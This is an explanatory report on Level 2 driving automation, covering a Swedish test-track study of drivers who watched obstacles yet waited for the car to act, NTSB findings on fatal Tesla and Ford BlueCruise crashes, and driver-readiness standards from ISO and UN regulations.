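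Attention still played some part. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who did not crash, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the third experiment, 38 per cent of the drivers who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of the others. However, all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the final two seconds.

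The drivers' own accounts suggest that some crashed because they expected the car to act. One who hit the garbage bag had been about to steer but held back "because I thought the car would steer away from the bag". Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a separate analysis by Gustavsson and colleagues, in which 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, despite having been told otherwise.

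### Why a driver waits

Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch. The driver sees the obstacle but waits because they expect the car to brake or steer. By the time they realise it won't, it may be too late to avoid a crash.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and responds when the prediction turns out wrong. One important signal in driving is looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer. For a stationary object of width *w*, seen from distance *d* in a car travelling at speed *v*, the image grows at a rate of approximately:

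*wv* / *d*²

Halving the distance to an obstacle makes its image grow four times as fast. Drivers who expect the car to brake accept more of this looming before they act than drivers who expect to brake themselves, because some looming is normal before an automatic system responds. Based on the median steering times above, the obstacle's image was growing about three times as fast when high-trust drivers steered as when low-trust drivers did.

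Pipkorn and colleagues support this theory with work by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front. When the system gave no warning that it had failed to brake, drivers responded later than people using ordinary cruise control, who knew they had to brake themselves. The theory fits the track results well, but neither analysis measured what drivers expected before the obstacle appeared.

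Waiting for the car to act differs from distraction by another task and from drowsiness. Only two of the 76 drivers reported extreme sleepiness, and none fell asleep. Mind wandering is harder to rule out, because a person can look straight ahead while thinking about something else. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the object until the lead car swerved, although they had been looking towards it when it first came into view. Victor and colleagues acknowledge that these drivers may have looked without seeing, but think it more likely that they were paying attention and predicted wrongly. That explanation is most convincing for the last three seconds, when the object was in plain view.

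A reminder to look at the road can regain a distracted driver's attention, but a driver already watching the obstacle needs to know that the car will not brake.

### What the track could not reproduce

No one drove the same course manually, so the study cannot show how many of the 21 crashes were due to automation. Some people might have driven into a garbage bag even without automation, but few would knowingly drive into a stationary car, and eight of the 30 drivers who encountered the inflatable car hit it.

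The drivers knew they were in an experiment, and test leaders rode with them. Some who hit the bag said that this was a controlled test and that a collision would probably not have been dangerous. Two said they had decided not to intervene. They might have been less willing to wait in real traffic.

Drivers also rated their trust after the event, so those who had just crashed may have reported more trust to explain why they had done nothing. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. In a takeover experiment, Körber, Baseler and Bengler raised or lowered drivers' trust and found more collisions when it was high, which is some evidence that trust is a cause.

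The simulated system was also unusually reliable, keeping its lane and following distance almost perfectly for half an hour. Drivers have more reason to stay involved when a car sometimes wanders or its automation drops out. A highly reliable system may therefore lead to more of these crashes per hazard, while leaving fewer hazards for the driver to handle. The 28 per cent crash rate applies only to drivers who met this obstacle and doesn't measure crashes per kilometre. With 76 drivers, its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 19 to 39 per cent.

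Half an hour is a short time to form expectations, and longer use could correct or strengthen them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, followed people using a real Level 2 system. It reported in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start.

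Experiencing a failure may not correct drivers' expectations for long either. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five later hit the bag. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) found a similar pattern in a Level 3 simulator, where drivers' trust fell immediately after a failure but later recovered fully.

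### Later studies of drivers who watch and wait

The nearest thing to a replication is *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021), a US study of 96 drivers. The researchers told some drivers that a Level 2 car's steering was highly capable and others that it was less so. For some drivers, this description did not match the car. On a test track, either the car then left its lane or a vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a slow one. Thirteen drivers had not reacted after six seconds, when the experimenter intervened. Drivers who did not respond in the usual way were nearly always attentive, and many already had their hands on the wheel. Several of those approaching the slow vehicle said they wanted to "see what the car would do".

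Waiting was less of a mistake in this study than in the Swedish one, because the cruise control could slow the car for the vehicle ahead. This study confirms that attentive drivers wait, but gives no comparable crash rate. On public roads, drivers told in training that the steering was highly capable had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time. The training had no significant effect on how quickly drivers resolved the emergency.

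Simulator work also suggests that drivers can see a hazard and still be slow to act. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first manoeuvre later with Level 2 automation than when driving manually, and came closer in time to a collision. How soon they looked at the hazard differed in only one case, which the researchers suspected was due to chance.

Another simulator study, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, casts further doubt on instructions as a countermeasure. When the car braked for no reason, 25 of 32 drivers failed to override it with the accelerator. Sixteen of the 32 had received information of the kind found in a car manual, and at least nine of those 16 failed.

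The result on hands seems to apply less well to steering failures. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better…*, studied cars that drifted out of their lane without warning. Drivers holding the wheel first steered after an average of 3.7 seconds, compared with 8.5 for those with their hands off, and all the hands-on drivers acted before the car crossed the lane boundary. The two results are compatible because drivers holding the wheel can feel a drifting car move it or pull against their hands, but they feel nothing unusual when the car heads straight for a garbage bag.

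Even so, fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023) found that drivers allowed to take their hands off the wheel did not take longer to intervene at system limits, provided a camera checked that they were watching the road. fka, a German engineering company, wrote the report for Germany's car industry association, using field data and four simulator studies. The report also found that drivers who misread the car's display could fail to intervene at all.

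Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the expectation itself in *From Awareness to Intent*, a 48-person simulator study of silent Level 2 failures. They projected information onto the windscreen. One display drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Another showed the car's planned path, which might run straight through the hazard. The boxes improved situation awareness the most, which appeared to explain the improvement in takeovers, while the planned path increased trust the most. Given the results from the Swedish track, greater trust is a benefit only if it falls when the car misses something.

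### What eye and hand sensors can detect

A driver monitoring system can measure where drivers are looking and whether their hands are on the wheel. Seven drivers in the track study crashed while holding the wheel and watching the road, but others with the same readings steered in time. The sensors could not have shown at that moment which drivers intended to intervene. The 2025 ISO specification treats this intention as a separate part of readiness.

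Drivers' behaviour over a whole drive may help predict who will crash. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) analysed the whole drive for 54 of the drivers. Those who later crashed tended to look at the road ahead too little, to fix their gaze narrowly on the centre of the road, or to respond slowly to the reminders. An algorithm that combined these three patterns very accurately identified the drivers who crashed. The algorithm came from the same experiments, so it still needs testing on other drivers and hazards.

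Even if the algorithm works elsewhere, it estimates crash risk from a driver's habits, and a driver with good habits can still believe that the car will brake. Victor and colleagues asked drivers afterwards what they had expected, when the outcome could have influenced their answers. Asking beforehand would avoid that problem, but it would also alert drivers that the car might not act.

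## Level 2 crashes: what investigators found about the drivers

In the Swedish experiments, researchers filmed the drivers and questioned them afterwards. After a crash on a public road, investigators have to infer the driver's state mainly from whatever the car recorded. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, did this for a Tesla that crashed in Mountain View, California, in 2018 and for two Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia in 2024. All three crashes were fatal. In each, a Level 2 system was engaged, and neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved to avoid the collision. These three drivers were probably looking at a screen, whereas those who crashed on the Swedish track had looked towards the obstacle.

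### Mountain View

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old engineer was driving to work on US Highway 101 using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Near an exit on the left, the car moved out of its lane into the paved wedge between the highway and the exit ramp. According to the NTSB, it hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h). The driver died in hospital.

Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes when a Tesla crashed in Mountain View, killing the driver. *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain View Crash* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) quotes the board's preliminary finding that the car gave two visual alerts and one audible alert for the driver to put his hands on the wheel, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. The car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 34 seconds in the last minute, but ISHN reported that it did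 not detect them in the final six seconds.

The car began to steer left seven seconds before impact. An engineer quoted in the UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel, U.S. Investigators Say* found it striking that the car gave no alert as it drove into the barrier. It sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph in the last three seconds, according to the findings Carrushome quotes. The cruise control was set to 75 mph, as Teslarati's *NTSB Prelim Report on fatal Tesla Model X crash* noted, so the car was probably returning to that speed once it had no vehicle to follow.

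Tesla said the driver had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view of the barrier, according to Tesla Motors Club's *NTSB Releases Preliminary Report on Autopilot Crash* (2018). Phone records showed that a strategy game was active during his commute.

He also had good reason to distrust the car at that spot. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reported that Autopilot had steered towards the same area days earlier and that he had corrected it in time. He had told relatives that this had happened there several times. ABC7 News' *Driver in 2018 fatal Mountain View Tesla crash was playing video game* reported that the left lane line was faded and that Autopilot followed a bolder line towards the barrier. He crashed despite knowing about the fault, and was probably looking at his phone at the time.

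The board found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car out of the lane because of the system's limitations, and the driver's failure to respond. It attributed that failure to distraction, likely from the game, and to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash.

### San Antonio

Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways while a camera on the steering column tracks their gaze. The system warns drivers who look away from the road for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road normally restarts the count. The NTSB's final report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), describes the system and reconstructs both Ford crashes.

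At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford hands-free with BlueCruise on Interstate 10 at just under 75 mph (120 km/h), 5 mph above the limit. A Honda was stopped in his lane. Its driver had a very high blood alcohol level, but the board could not determine why he had stopped. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver ahead of the Ford changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The Ford hit the Honda and killed its driver.

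Twenty-nine seconds before impact, and again at eight seconds, BlueCruise warned the Ford driver to look at the road. Gold and colleagues gave their distracted drivers less than eight seconds to take over, but a takeover request requires the driver to act. The Ford driver could cancel the BlueCruise alert with a brief glance at the road.

The log shows where he looked in the last five seconds:

- 1.4 seconds at the central screen, then 0.4 at the road;
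- 1.6 seconds at the screen, then 0.4 at the road;
- 1.0 second at the screen, then 0.2 at the road.

He therefore spent one second in five looking ahead. Each glance at the screen lasted under two seconds, the maximum that federal guidelines recommend for in-car devices, but his looks at the road between them were too short for him to recognise that the Honda was stationary. The board estimated that, including the two earlier lapses, he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Yet BlueCruise classed him as attentive throughout the final five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

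The driver told police that he had been following directions to a charging station and "saw a black thing, and that's about all". He later told Ford that he was definitely paying attention to the road. A camera image from two seconds before impact shows his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open, which could be a blink. The board found no evidence of fatigue, and police found no sign of intoxication.

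The driver would have had to intervene even if the car's sensors had identified the Honda early. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for vehicles it has never detected moving, because mistaking a sign or bridge for a car could cause dangerous braking. The owner's manual does not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on but never triggered, and Ford told the board that it would not expect current systems to respond reliably to a stationary car at night at that speed.

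The board determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely from the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash.

### Philadelphia

A week later, at 3:16 am on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford hands-free with BlueCruise on Interstate 95, at about 72 mph (117 km/h) in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Both men died; one was standing outside and the other was getting out of his car.

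Twenty-six seconds before impact, BlueCruise warned the driver to look at the road, and three seconds later it registered her eyes as back on the road. For the last five seconds, it recorded her gaze on the windscreen and classed her, with high confidence, as attentive. But the camera image from two seconds before impact shows her forearms on the steering wheel and a dark rectangular object in her left hand, with her thumb wrapped around it.

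Investigators tested whether the system could have mistaken looking at a phone for looking at the road by putting another driver in the same model of car and matching his position to hers. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel, the system correctly registered that he was looking away from the road. When he looked at a phone held there, upright or sideways, the system registered his gaze as on the windscreen. The camera sits below the top of the wheel and points at the driver's face, so it cannot capture something held between the wheel and the windscreen. The test involved only one driver in a parked car, but it shows that the error was possible. Investigators never obtained the woman's phone, so the board calls phone use likely rather than certain.

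She was also drunk. The board estimated from a hospital test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. She had cannabis in her blood too, though its effect is unclear. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case was still pending.

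BlueCruise's camera system does not check for impairment or drowsiness. Ford has a separate feature that monitors for low alertness, but it relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it does not work when the Level 2 system is steering.

The curve and crest of the road limited the Ford driver's clear view of the Elantra to at most about five seconds at 72 mph. At the speed limit, she could have had nearly eight. Another car swerved around the stopped vehicles just ahead of her, and investigators could not tell how long it had blocked her view. The Ford's computer requested a collision warning only in the last fifth of a second before the crash, too late to help.

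The board listed alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely from a phone, as the reasons she failed to respond. It linked the distraction to her overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. Her speed contributed to the crash, as did Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run so far above the speed limit.

### What the monitoring systems registered

| | Mountain View | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
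|---|---|---|---|
| Last attention alert | More than 15 minutes before | 8 seconds before | 26 seconds before |
| What the car monitored | Force on the wheel | Gaze | Gaze |
| Reading before impact | No hands for 6 seconds | Attentive | Attentive |
| Driver's hands | Not detected on the wheel | Off the wheel | Holding an object, forearms on the wheel |
| Driver's likely state | Distracted by a phone game | Distracted by navigation | Drunk and distracted by a phone |

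Tesla's sensor correctly detected that the driver had stopped applying force to the wheel, but the car did not alert him for more than six seconds. Even a prompt alert would have addressed only his hands, and he was probably not watching the road. Ensar Becic, a human performance specialist at the NTSB, called steering force "a poor surrogate measure" of the driver, according to WHDH.

In San Antonio, the camera measured the driver's glances well enough for investigators to reconstruct them to within a fifth of a second. The fault was in the rule the system used to judge attention from those glances. In Philadelphia, a better rule for adding up glances would probably not have helped in the last five seconds before the crash, because the system had already classified the driver's gaze at the phone as gaze at the road.

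The requirements of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, address both failures. To earn top marks, a car must warn a driver who looks away for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver would probably have exceeded that limit. The car must also detect a phone held near the top of the wheel.

### Recommendations and replies

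The NTSB can only recommend changes. In 2017, after an earlier fatal Tesla crash in Florida, it asked six carmakers that relied on steering force to find a better way of checking that drivers were engaged. At the board's 2020 meeting on the Mountain View crash, its chairman said only Tesla had not replied.

After that meeting, the board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to develop performance standards for driver monitoring with SAE International and then require them in every new Level 2 car. According to the NTSB, NHTSA (2020) replied in June that it was continuing its research and had representatives on two relevant SAE committees. Five years later, NHTSA told the board that SAE International had shown no interest in helping to write the standards, but that NHTSA had the expertise to write them alone. NHTSA presented initial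 research results in November 2025. When the board issued its final report on the Ford crashes in March 2026, the United States still had no such standard.

After NHTSA investigated Autopilot for safety defects, Tesla recalled about two million US cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls meant to keep drivers engaged. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the changes were adequate.

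In its 2026 report, the board replaced its earlier request for standards with a more specific one. It asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that can:

- warn about short glances away from the road that add up over time;
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it;
- give alerts early and often enough to keep the driver's eyes off the road as little as possible.

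It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles, to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit speeding. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing Level 2 systems that keep drivers involved, instead of relying only on alerts after drivers stop paying attention.

Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and noted that one of the drivers had been drinking, Shepardson reported for Reuters. It also told CNN that the board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA. That is compatible with the board's criticism that Ford's driver monitoring worked as designed but the design was inadequate. NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

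The board also repeated its call for all new vehicles to have technology that detects drunk drivers. Congress had required a final rule on this by November 2024. In its 2025 regulatory agenda, NHTSA expected to finish analysing comments on an early notice by November 2026 and gave no date for a rule.

### What crashes cannot show

Investigators study crashes, so their files contain almost no successful takeovers. The Mountain View driver's earlier correction is a rare exception, and investigators learned of it only because he later died at the same place. Three crashes can show how monitoring fails, but not how often drivers fail to respond or whether they fail more often with Level 2 than without it.

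They also do not establish what would have happened in manual driving. Two other drivers encountered the same stopped vehicles as the Fords. In San Antonio, one who was controlling her own speed changed lanes safely. In Philadelphia, the other avoided the stopped cars but lost control and hit the roadside barriers. A drunk driver holding a phone might well have crashed without BlueCruise, although the automation may have made it easier to hold the phone.

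Overreliance is the least certain of the board's findings. Investigators interviewed neither Ford driver, so they inferred it from the pattern of distraction and, in Philadelphia, from the driver probably having held her phone in a position that avoided alerts. But she might have chosen that position because it was convenient. The board also concluded that unfamiliarity with BlueCruise played no part in either crash, although it could not determine how much experience the Philadelphia driver had. In some earlier Level 2 cases, the board inferred disengagement from a driver's failure to respond to an obvious hazard. The Swedish track study weakens that inference, since its drivers saw the obstacle and still waited too long.

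A crash rate would be more informative than individual cases, but calculating one requires the number of crashes and the distance driven with Level 2 engaged, and the United States has no reliable national figures for either. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes in which Level 2 was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 and Ford 35. This gap partly reflects how well the companies detect crashes. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data the cars sent automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an owners' forum and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the distance driven with automation on, but NHTSA has not done so.

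Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing similar cars with and without Level 2. *Convenience or Safety System?* (Cicchino, 2024), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that the NTSB cites, compared Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 that had Level 2 with the same or similar vehicles that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After accounting for factors such as headlight quality, it found no reduction in crash rates from adding Level 2. Because emergency braking prevents crashes by itself, a Level 2 car might have fewer crashes than an older car even if Level 2 prevented none.

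The result does not rule out a modest benefit or harm. The study compared cars by their equipment, and drivers use Level 2 for only part of their driving. Suppose a tenth of a car's crashes would normally happen in the conditions where its owner uses the system. If Level 2 cut those crashes by 20 per cent, the car's total would fall by only 2 per cent, which would be hard to detect. The study's cars were also older than the Fords and had earlier systems.

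Studies of everyday driving better show how drivers behave when they don't crash. The board cites several in which people looked away from the road for longer or used devices more when using Level 2 than when driving manually. In one, by Mueller and colleagues (2025), drivers whose system required hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

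## The 2025 ISO specification on driver readiness at Level 2

The Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia judged their drivers' attention by gaze, and classed both as attentive just before they crashed. A driver needs more than a well-aimed gaze to step in. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a technical specification for Level 2 published that October, defines driver readiness as the driver's "current ability to safely assume" some or all of the driving while the automation is in use. It divides readiness into three dimensions:

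- Availability covers the basic conditions for stepping in, such as being alert, receptive and physically able to use the controls.
- Engagement in the dynamic driving task covers what the driver does to carry out the part of driving that the car leaves to them. At Level 2 this is mainly watching for hazards and supervising the system.
- Intention to intervene covers how the driver decides to start an intervention.

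ISO wrote the specification to summarise existing research and rules, and to give engineers and regulators common terms for comparing monitoring systems. It contains no technical requirements that a carmaker could pass or fail, and it sets no thresholds for how drowsy a driver may be, how long they may look away or how soon the car must warn them.

### Four drivers behind the same wheel

Suppose a stopped lorry comes into view ahead of a Level 2 car that will not brake for it. Each of four possible drivers has a different result on the three dimensions.

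| Driver | Availability | Engagement | Intention to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Alert but on a phone | Mostly present, with one hand occupied | Missing while reading | Probably present after looking up |
| Watching but daydreaming | Present | Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere | Probably present after noticing the lorry |
| Watching, confident the car will brake | Present | Present | Missing, or too late |

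A loud noise might be enough for the sleeping driver and the phone user. The daydreamer is already looking at the road, so a message to watch it would not help. The confident driver has seen the lorry but needs to know that the car will not stop. A camera can usually distinguish the first two drivers from the others, but the daydreamer and the confident driver may look identical on camera.

The main evidence for treating intention as a separate dimension is the Swedish track study, in which drivers watched an obstacle and waited for the car to act. ISO describes all 21 drivers who crashed as having their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but only seven were holding the wheel 15 seconds before the collision. The study still supports the separate dimension, but it is weaker evidence about the value of holding the wheel than ISO's description implies.

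### Current ability and likely success

ISO's 2020 technical report treated readiness as a predictor of how well an intervention will go, a concept close to the likelihood of a successful takeover. But this likelihood also depends on the hazard, the road and the time available. The same driver, equally alert, might be almost certain to avoid a lorry ten seconds away but likely to hit one two seconds away.

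The 2025 wording refers to the driver's ability at that moment, which a car could in principle assess before any hazard appears. Researchers would still have to check the assessment against the outcomes of real takeovers. Because the wording includes "safely", readiness also still depends on the situation, since ability that is enough on an empty motorway may be too little in heavy traffic. Resource models of readiness account for this by comparing the driver's available resources with the demands of the situation.

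"Ability" is an odd word for the third dimension, because a driver who waits for the car to brake is able to brake and might count as ready in ordinary English. The 2025 ISO specification adds a note that readiness includes the intention to intervene, which makes that driver less ready. The older view reaches the same result because waiting makes a crash more likely.

*General Safety Regulation* (Huysamen, Collins and Wardle, 2021), a study of Level 3 and Level 4 monitoring for the European Commission, used a looser formula in which the driver must be "available, ready, willing and able". "Willing" comes close to ISO's intention to intervene, but it does not quite capture the effect of trusting the car, because a driver who trusts it would still willingly brake if they thought it necessary.

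### Eyes off the road

People who watch for something rare soon become worse at noticing it. ISO cites a study of partial automation in which drivers' ability to detect an infrequent visual target declined within as little as 15 minutes.

Drivers also look away from the road more. Another study that ISO cites recorded 16 Tesla drivers on everyday trips with a system that required hands on the wheel. Immediately after they switched it on, glances downwards and at the centre of the dashboard increased by 18 per cent, and the proportion of driving with hands off the wheel increased by 32 per cent. These changes were too sudden to be a gradual loss of vigilance. The drivers may have relaxed because the car was steering, or they may have switched the system on when the road was already quiet. The study cannot establish which, because it was small and the drivers chose when to use the system.

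ISO found no direct evidence that distraction during Level 2 driving leads to more crashes. The evidence on glances comes from manual driving. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) cites a 2006 naturalistic study in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Mütze is an automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group.

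The two-second figure may not be exactly right for Level 2 cars. A Level 2 car keeps its lane and following distance while the driver looks away, which should make many long glances less dangerous than in an ordinary car. But a driver who has been supervising may need longer to work out what has changed. A two-second limit on single glances also would not have flagged the San Antonio driver in the last five seconds before the crash.

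### Mind wandering

A driver can lose track of the traffic without looking away. Studies of manual driving have linked mind wandering to slower responses to sudden events, higher speeds and shorter following distances.

In one study, 17 per cent of drivers hospitalised after causing a crash said mind wandering had contributed, compared with 9 per cent of those who were not at fault. ISO objects that nobody knows how often the same people daydreamed without crashing, and that they gave their accounts from memory. The drivers who were not at fault serve as a rough control group, which partly answers the first objection. The second is harder to answer because someone who has just caused a crash has a reason to look for an explanation.

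Long periods of Level 2 driving may encourage mind wandering, but ISO found no compelling evidence that Level 2 increases it or that mind wandering makes Level 2 driving less safe. The simulator results suggest that it could be detected from eye movements, because drivers whose minds wander seem to make fewer deliberate glances away from the centre of the road, such as checks of the mirrors or the dashboard. Their eyes may hardly move, while the gaze of distracted drivers is scattered. A system that scores drivers only on looking ahead would therefore rate a mind-wandering driver highly.

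### Drowsiness and its mixed effects

Long, straight, monotonous roads can make drivers drowsy within 20 to 30 minutes, even when they are steering. Many studies have found that drivers become drowsier with automation than in manual driving under similar conditions. In one of them, automation increased drowsiness at night in drivers who were already short of sleep, but not during the day in alert drivers. Drivers also tend to switch automation on when they feel drowsy, and the monotony of supervising it then makes them drowsier.

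ISO calls the findings on drowsiness and takeover performance "rather mixed", although even mild drowsiness slows people's responses and should therefore make takeovers worse. It suggests that the drives in most laboratory studies were too short, and the effects of severe sleepiness cannot be measured if a study ends before anyone becomes very sleepy. At Level 2, a drowsy driver might also never notice that a takeover is necessary, which experiments that sound a takeover request do not test.

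Nearly all the cars in these studies lacked a system for managing the driver's attention. The one exception warned drivers who kept their hands off the wheel for too long, which is not a direct sign of drowsiness. The studies therefore show how automation affects unmonitored drivers, and may overstate the problem in a newer car with a good driver-monitoring camera.

Huysamen and colleagues found that, at higher levels of automation, passive fatigue impairs both driving after a takeover and drivers' judgement of whether they are fit to drive. They add that another task may keep a driver alert. At Level 2, two of ISO's dimensions then conflict, because a game on a phone could improve the driver's availability but severely reduce their engagement. Huysamen and colleagues also found that the technology could not yet monitor drowsiness or cognitive attention continuously and reliably.

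### Losing the feel of the steering

A driver who is awake and watching may still steer badly just after taking over. Mole, Lappi and colleagues (2019), in *Getting back into the loop*, explain why by treating steering as a fast cycle in which the driver looks one or two seconds ahead, turns the wheel, sees how the car responds and adjusts. With practice, the driver learns how much to turn the wheel for a given view of the road. Mole and colleagues use the term perceptual-motor calibration for the process of keeping these movements correctly scaled.

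Driving keeps the calibration up to date. In one example, a driver hands control to the car at low speed on a dry road. By the time the car prompts the driver to take over at roadworks, it is travelling faster and rain has made the road slippery. The driver may realise this and slow down, but has had no physical practice at controlling the car in the new conditions.

Speed matters a great deal here. In a gentle turn, ignoring tyre slip, a car's sideways acceleration is approximately:

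*v*²*δ* / *L*

Here *v* is the speed, *δ* is the angle of the front wheels in radians and *L* is the distance between the axles. If a driver last steered at 60 km/h and takes over at 100 km/h, the same movement of the steering wheel produces about 2.8 times as much sideways acceleration. Tyre slip reduces the difference in a real car, but the driver still has to turn the steering wheel less than they did before.

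Calibration also depends on where the driver looks. Gaze and steering are tightly linked in manual driving because drivers look where they want to go and steer accordingly. A driver whose gaze has wandered has to restore that link while taking the wheel. Mole and colleagues, who reviewed 53 papers on takeovers, point out that researchers usually judge takeovers by reaction time and have rarely studied the mechanisms behind steering quality. Their review gives a well-reasoned explanation of how steering could suffer but does not estimate how often it does.

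Direct evidence for lost calibration is limited. In one experiment ISO describes, drivers steered too much after taking over, but the researchers had made the steering more sensitive while the automation was on. The result fits the rain example, since the car's response changed while the driver was not steering, but it does not show that calibration fades when the car's response stays the same. If it does fade, the loss seems to belong under ISO's first dimension, availability, which includes the driver's "motoric state". Neither a camera nor a sensor in the wheel could measure the loss before the driver begins to steer.

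### Hands on or hands off

Level 2 systems are either hands-on, requiring the driver to hold the wheel, or hands-off, letting the driver release it under certain conditions. The driver has the same duty to supervise in both. ISO avoids the common term "hands-free" because it might suggest that the driver's hands are free for other tasks.

Supporters of hands-on systems can point to an experiment with an unexpected steering fault. Drivers with their hands off the wheel steered too much or in the wrong direction and crossed the lane boundary more often than drivers with one hand on the wheel, who recovered much better. Hussain, Large and Harvey found a similar advantage when a car drifted out of its lane.

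ISO reports the argument that drivers could lose their calibration as easily in a hands-on car as in a hands-off one, because their hands follow the wheel without controlling it. Holding the wheel also did not help the seven drivers on the Swedish track who expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

The case for hands-off systems relies on the driver-monitoring camera, and fka's finding that hands-off drivers intervened no later than others also depended on it. Many older hands-on cars monitor only the steering wheel, so a hands-off car with a good camera may monitor its driver better, which makes it hard to compare the two types fairly. A study that gave both groups the same camera and alerts would show the effect of keeping hands on the wheel.

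Existing results suggest that keeping hands on the wheel helps most with steering faults and least with obstacles the car has not detected. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road would cover more failures than either requirement alone, but it would rule out hands-free driving, which drivers like.

### From a minute to eighteen seconds

UN regulations govern which of these systems a carmaker can sell in Europe and many other countries. Under UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, a lane-keeping system does not have to monitor anything about the driver except the hands. The car must show a warning within 15 seconds of the hands leaving the wheel and add a sound by 30 seconds. It must switch the system off within another 30 seconds, then sound an emergency signal for at least five seconds or until the driver holds the wheel.

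The driver can therefore let go of the wheel for a minute. Mütze points out that a car travelling at 120 km/h covers two kilometres in that time. In some cars, a weight attached to the wheel can fool the sensor.

UN Regulation 171, written specifically for driver control assistance systems, requires the car to monitor both hands and gaze. The original 2024 text, available on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, has much shorter limits. At speeds above 10 km/h, a driver who ignores every warning would reach each stage no later than this:

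| Latest time after letting go or looking away | Regulation 79, hands | Regulation 171, hands | Regulation 171, eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 15 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the eyes are on the road | 5 s |
| Stronger warning | 30 s | 15 or 20 s | 8 s |
| Order to take control | None | None required | 13 s |
| Final step | System off at 60 s | Car begins a safe stop at 25 or 30 s | Car begins a safe stop at 18 s |

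The final step, stopping the car, is an important change for a sleeping driver, who is not helped if the car only switches off its steering. Regulation 171 also requires a way to detect disengagement, such as a drowsiness check, when the driver has given no input for a long time. If a driver's lack of engagement leads to more than one of these stops, the car must be able to block the system for the rest of the trip.

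Mütze argued before the vote that the five-second limit on looking away was too long. EU rules for distraction warnings in ordinary cars allow 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, with an extra 1.5 seconds only in exceptional circumstances. He preferred two seconds, in line with the naturalistic evidence. The regulation kept the five-second limit but adopted ETSC's proposal not to count the dashboard as relevant to driving, so a long look at the central screen should trigger a warning.

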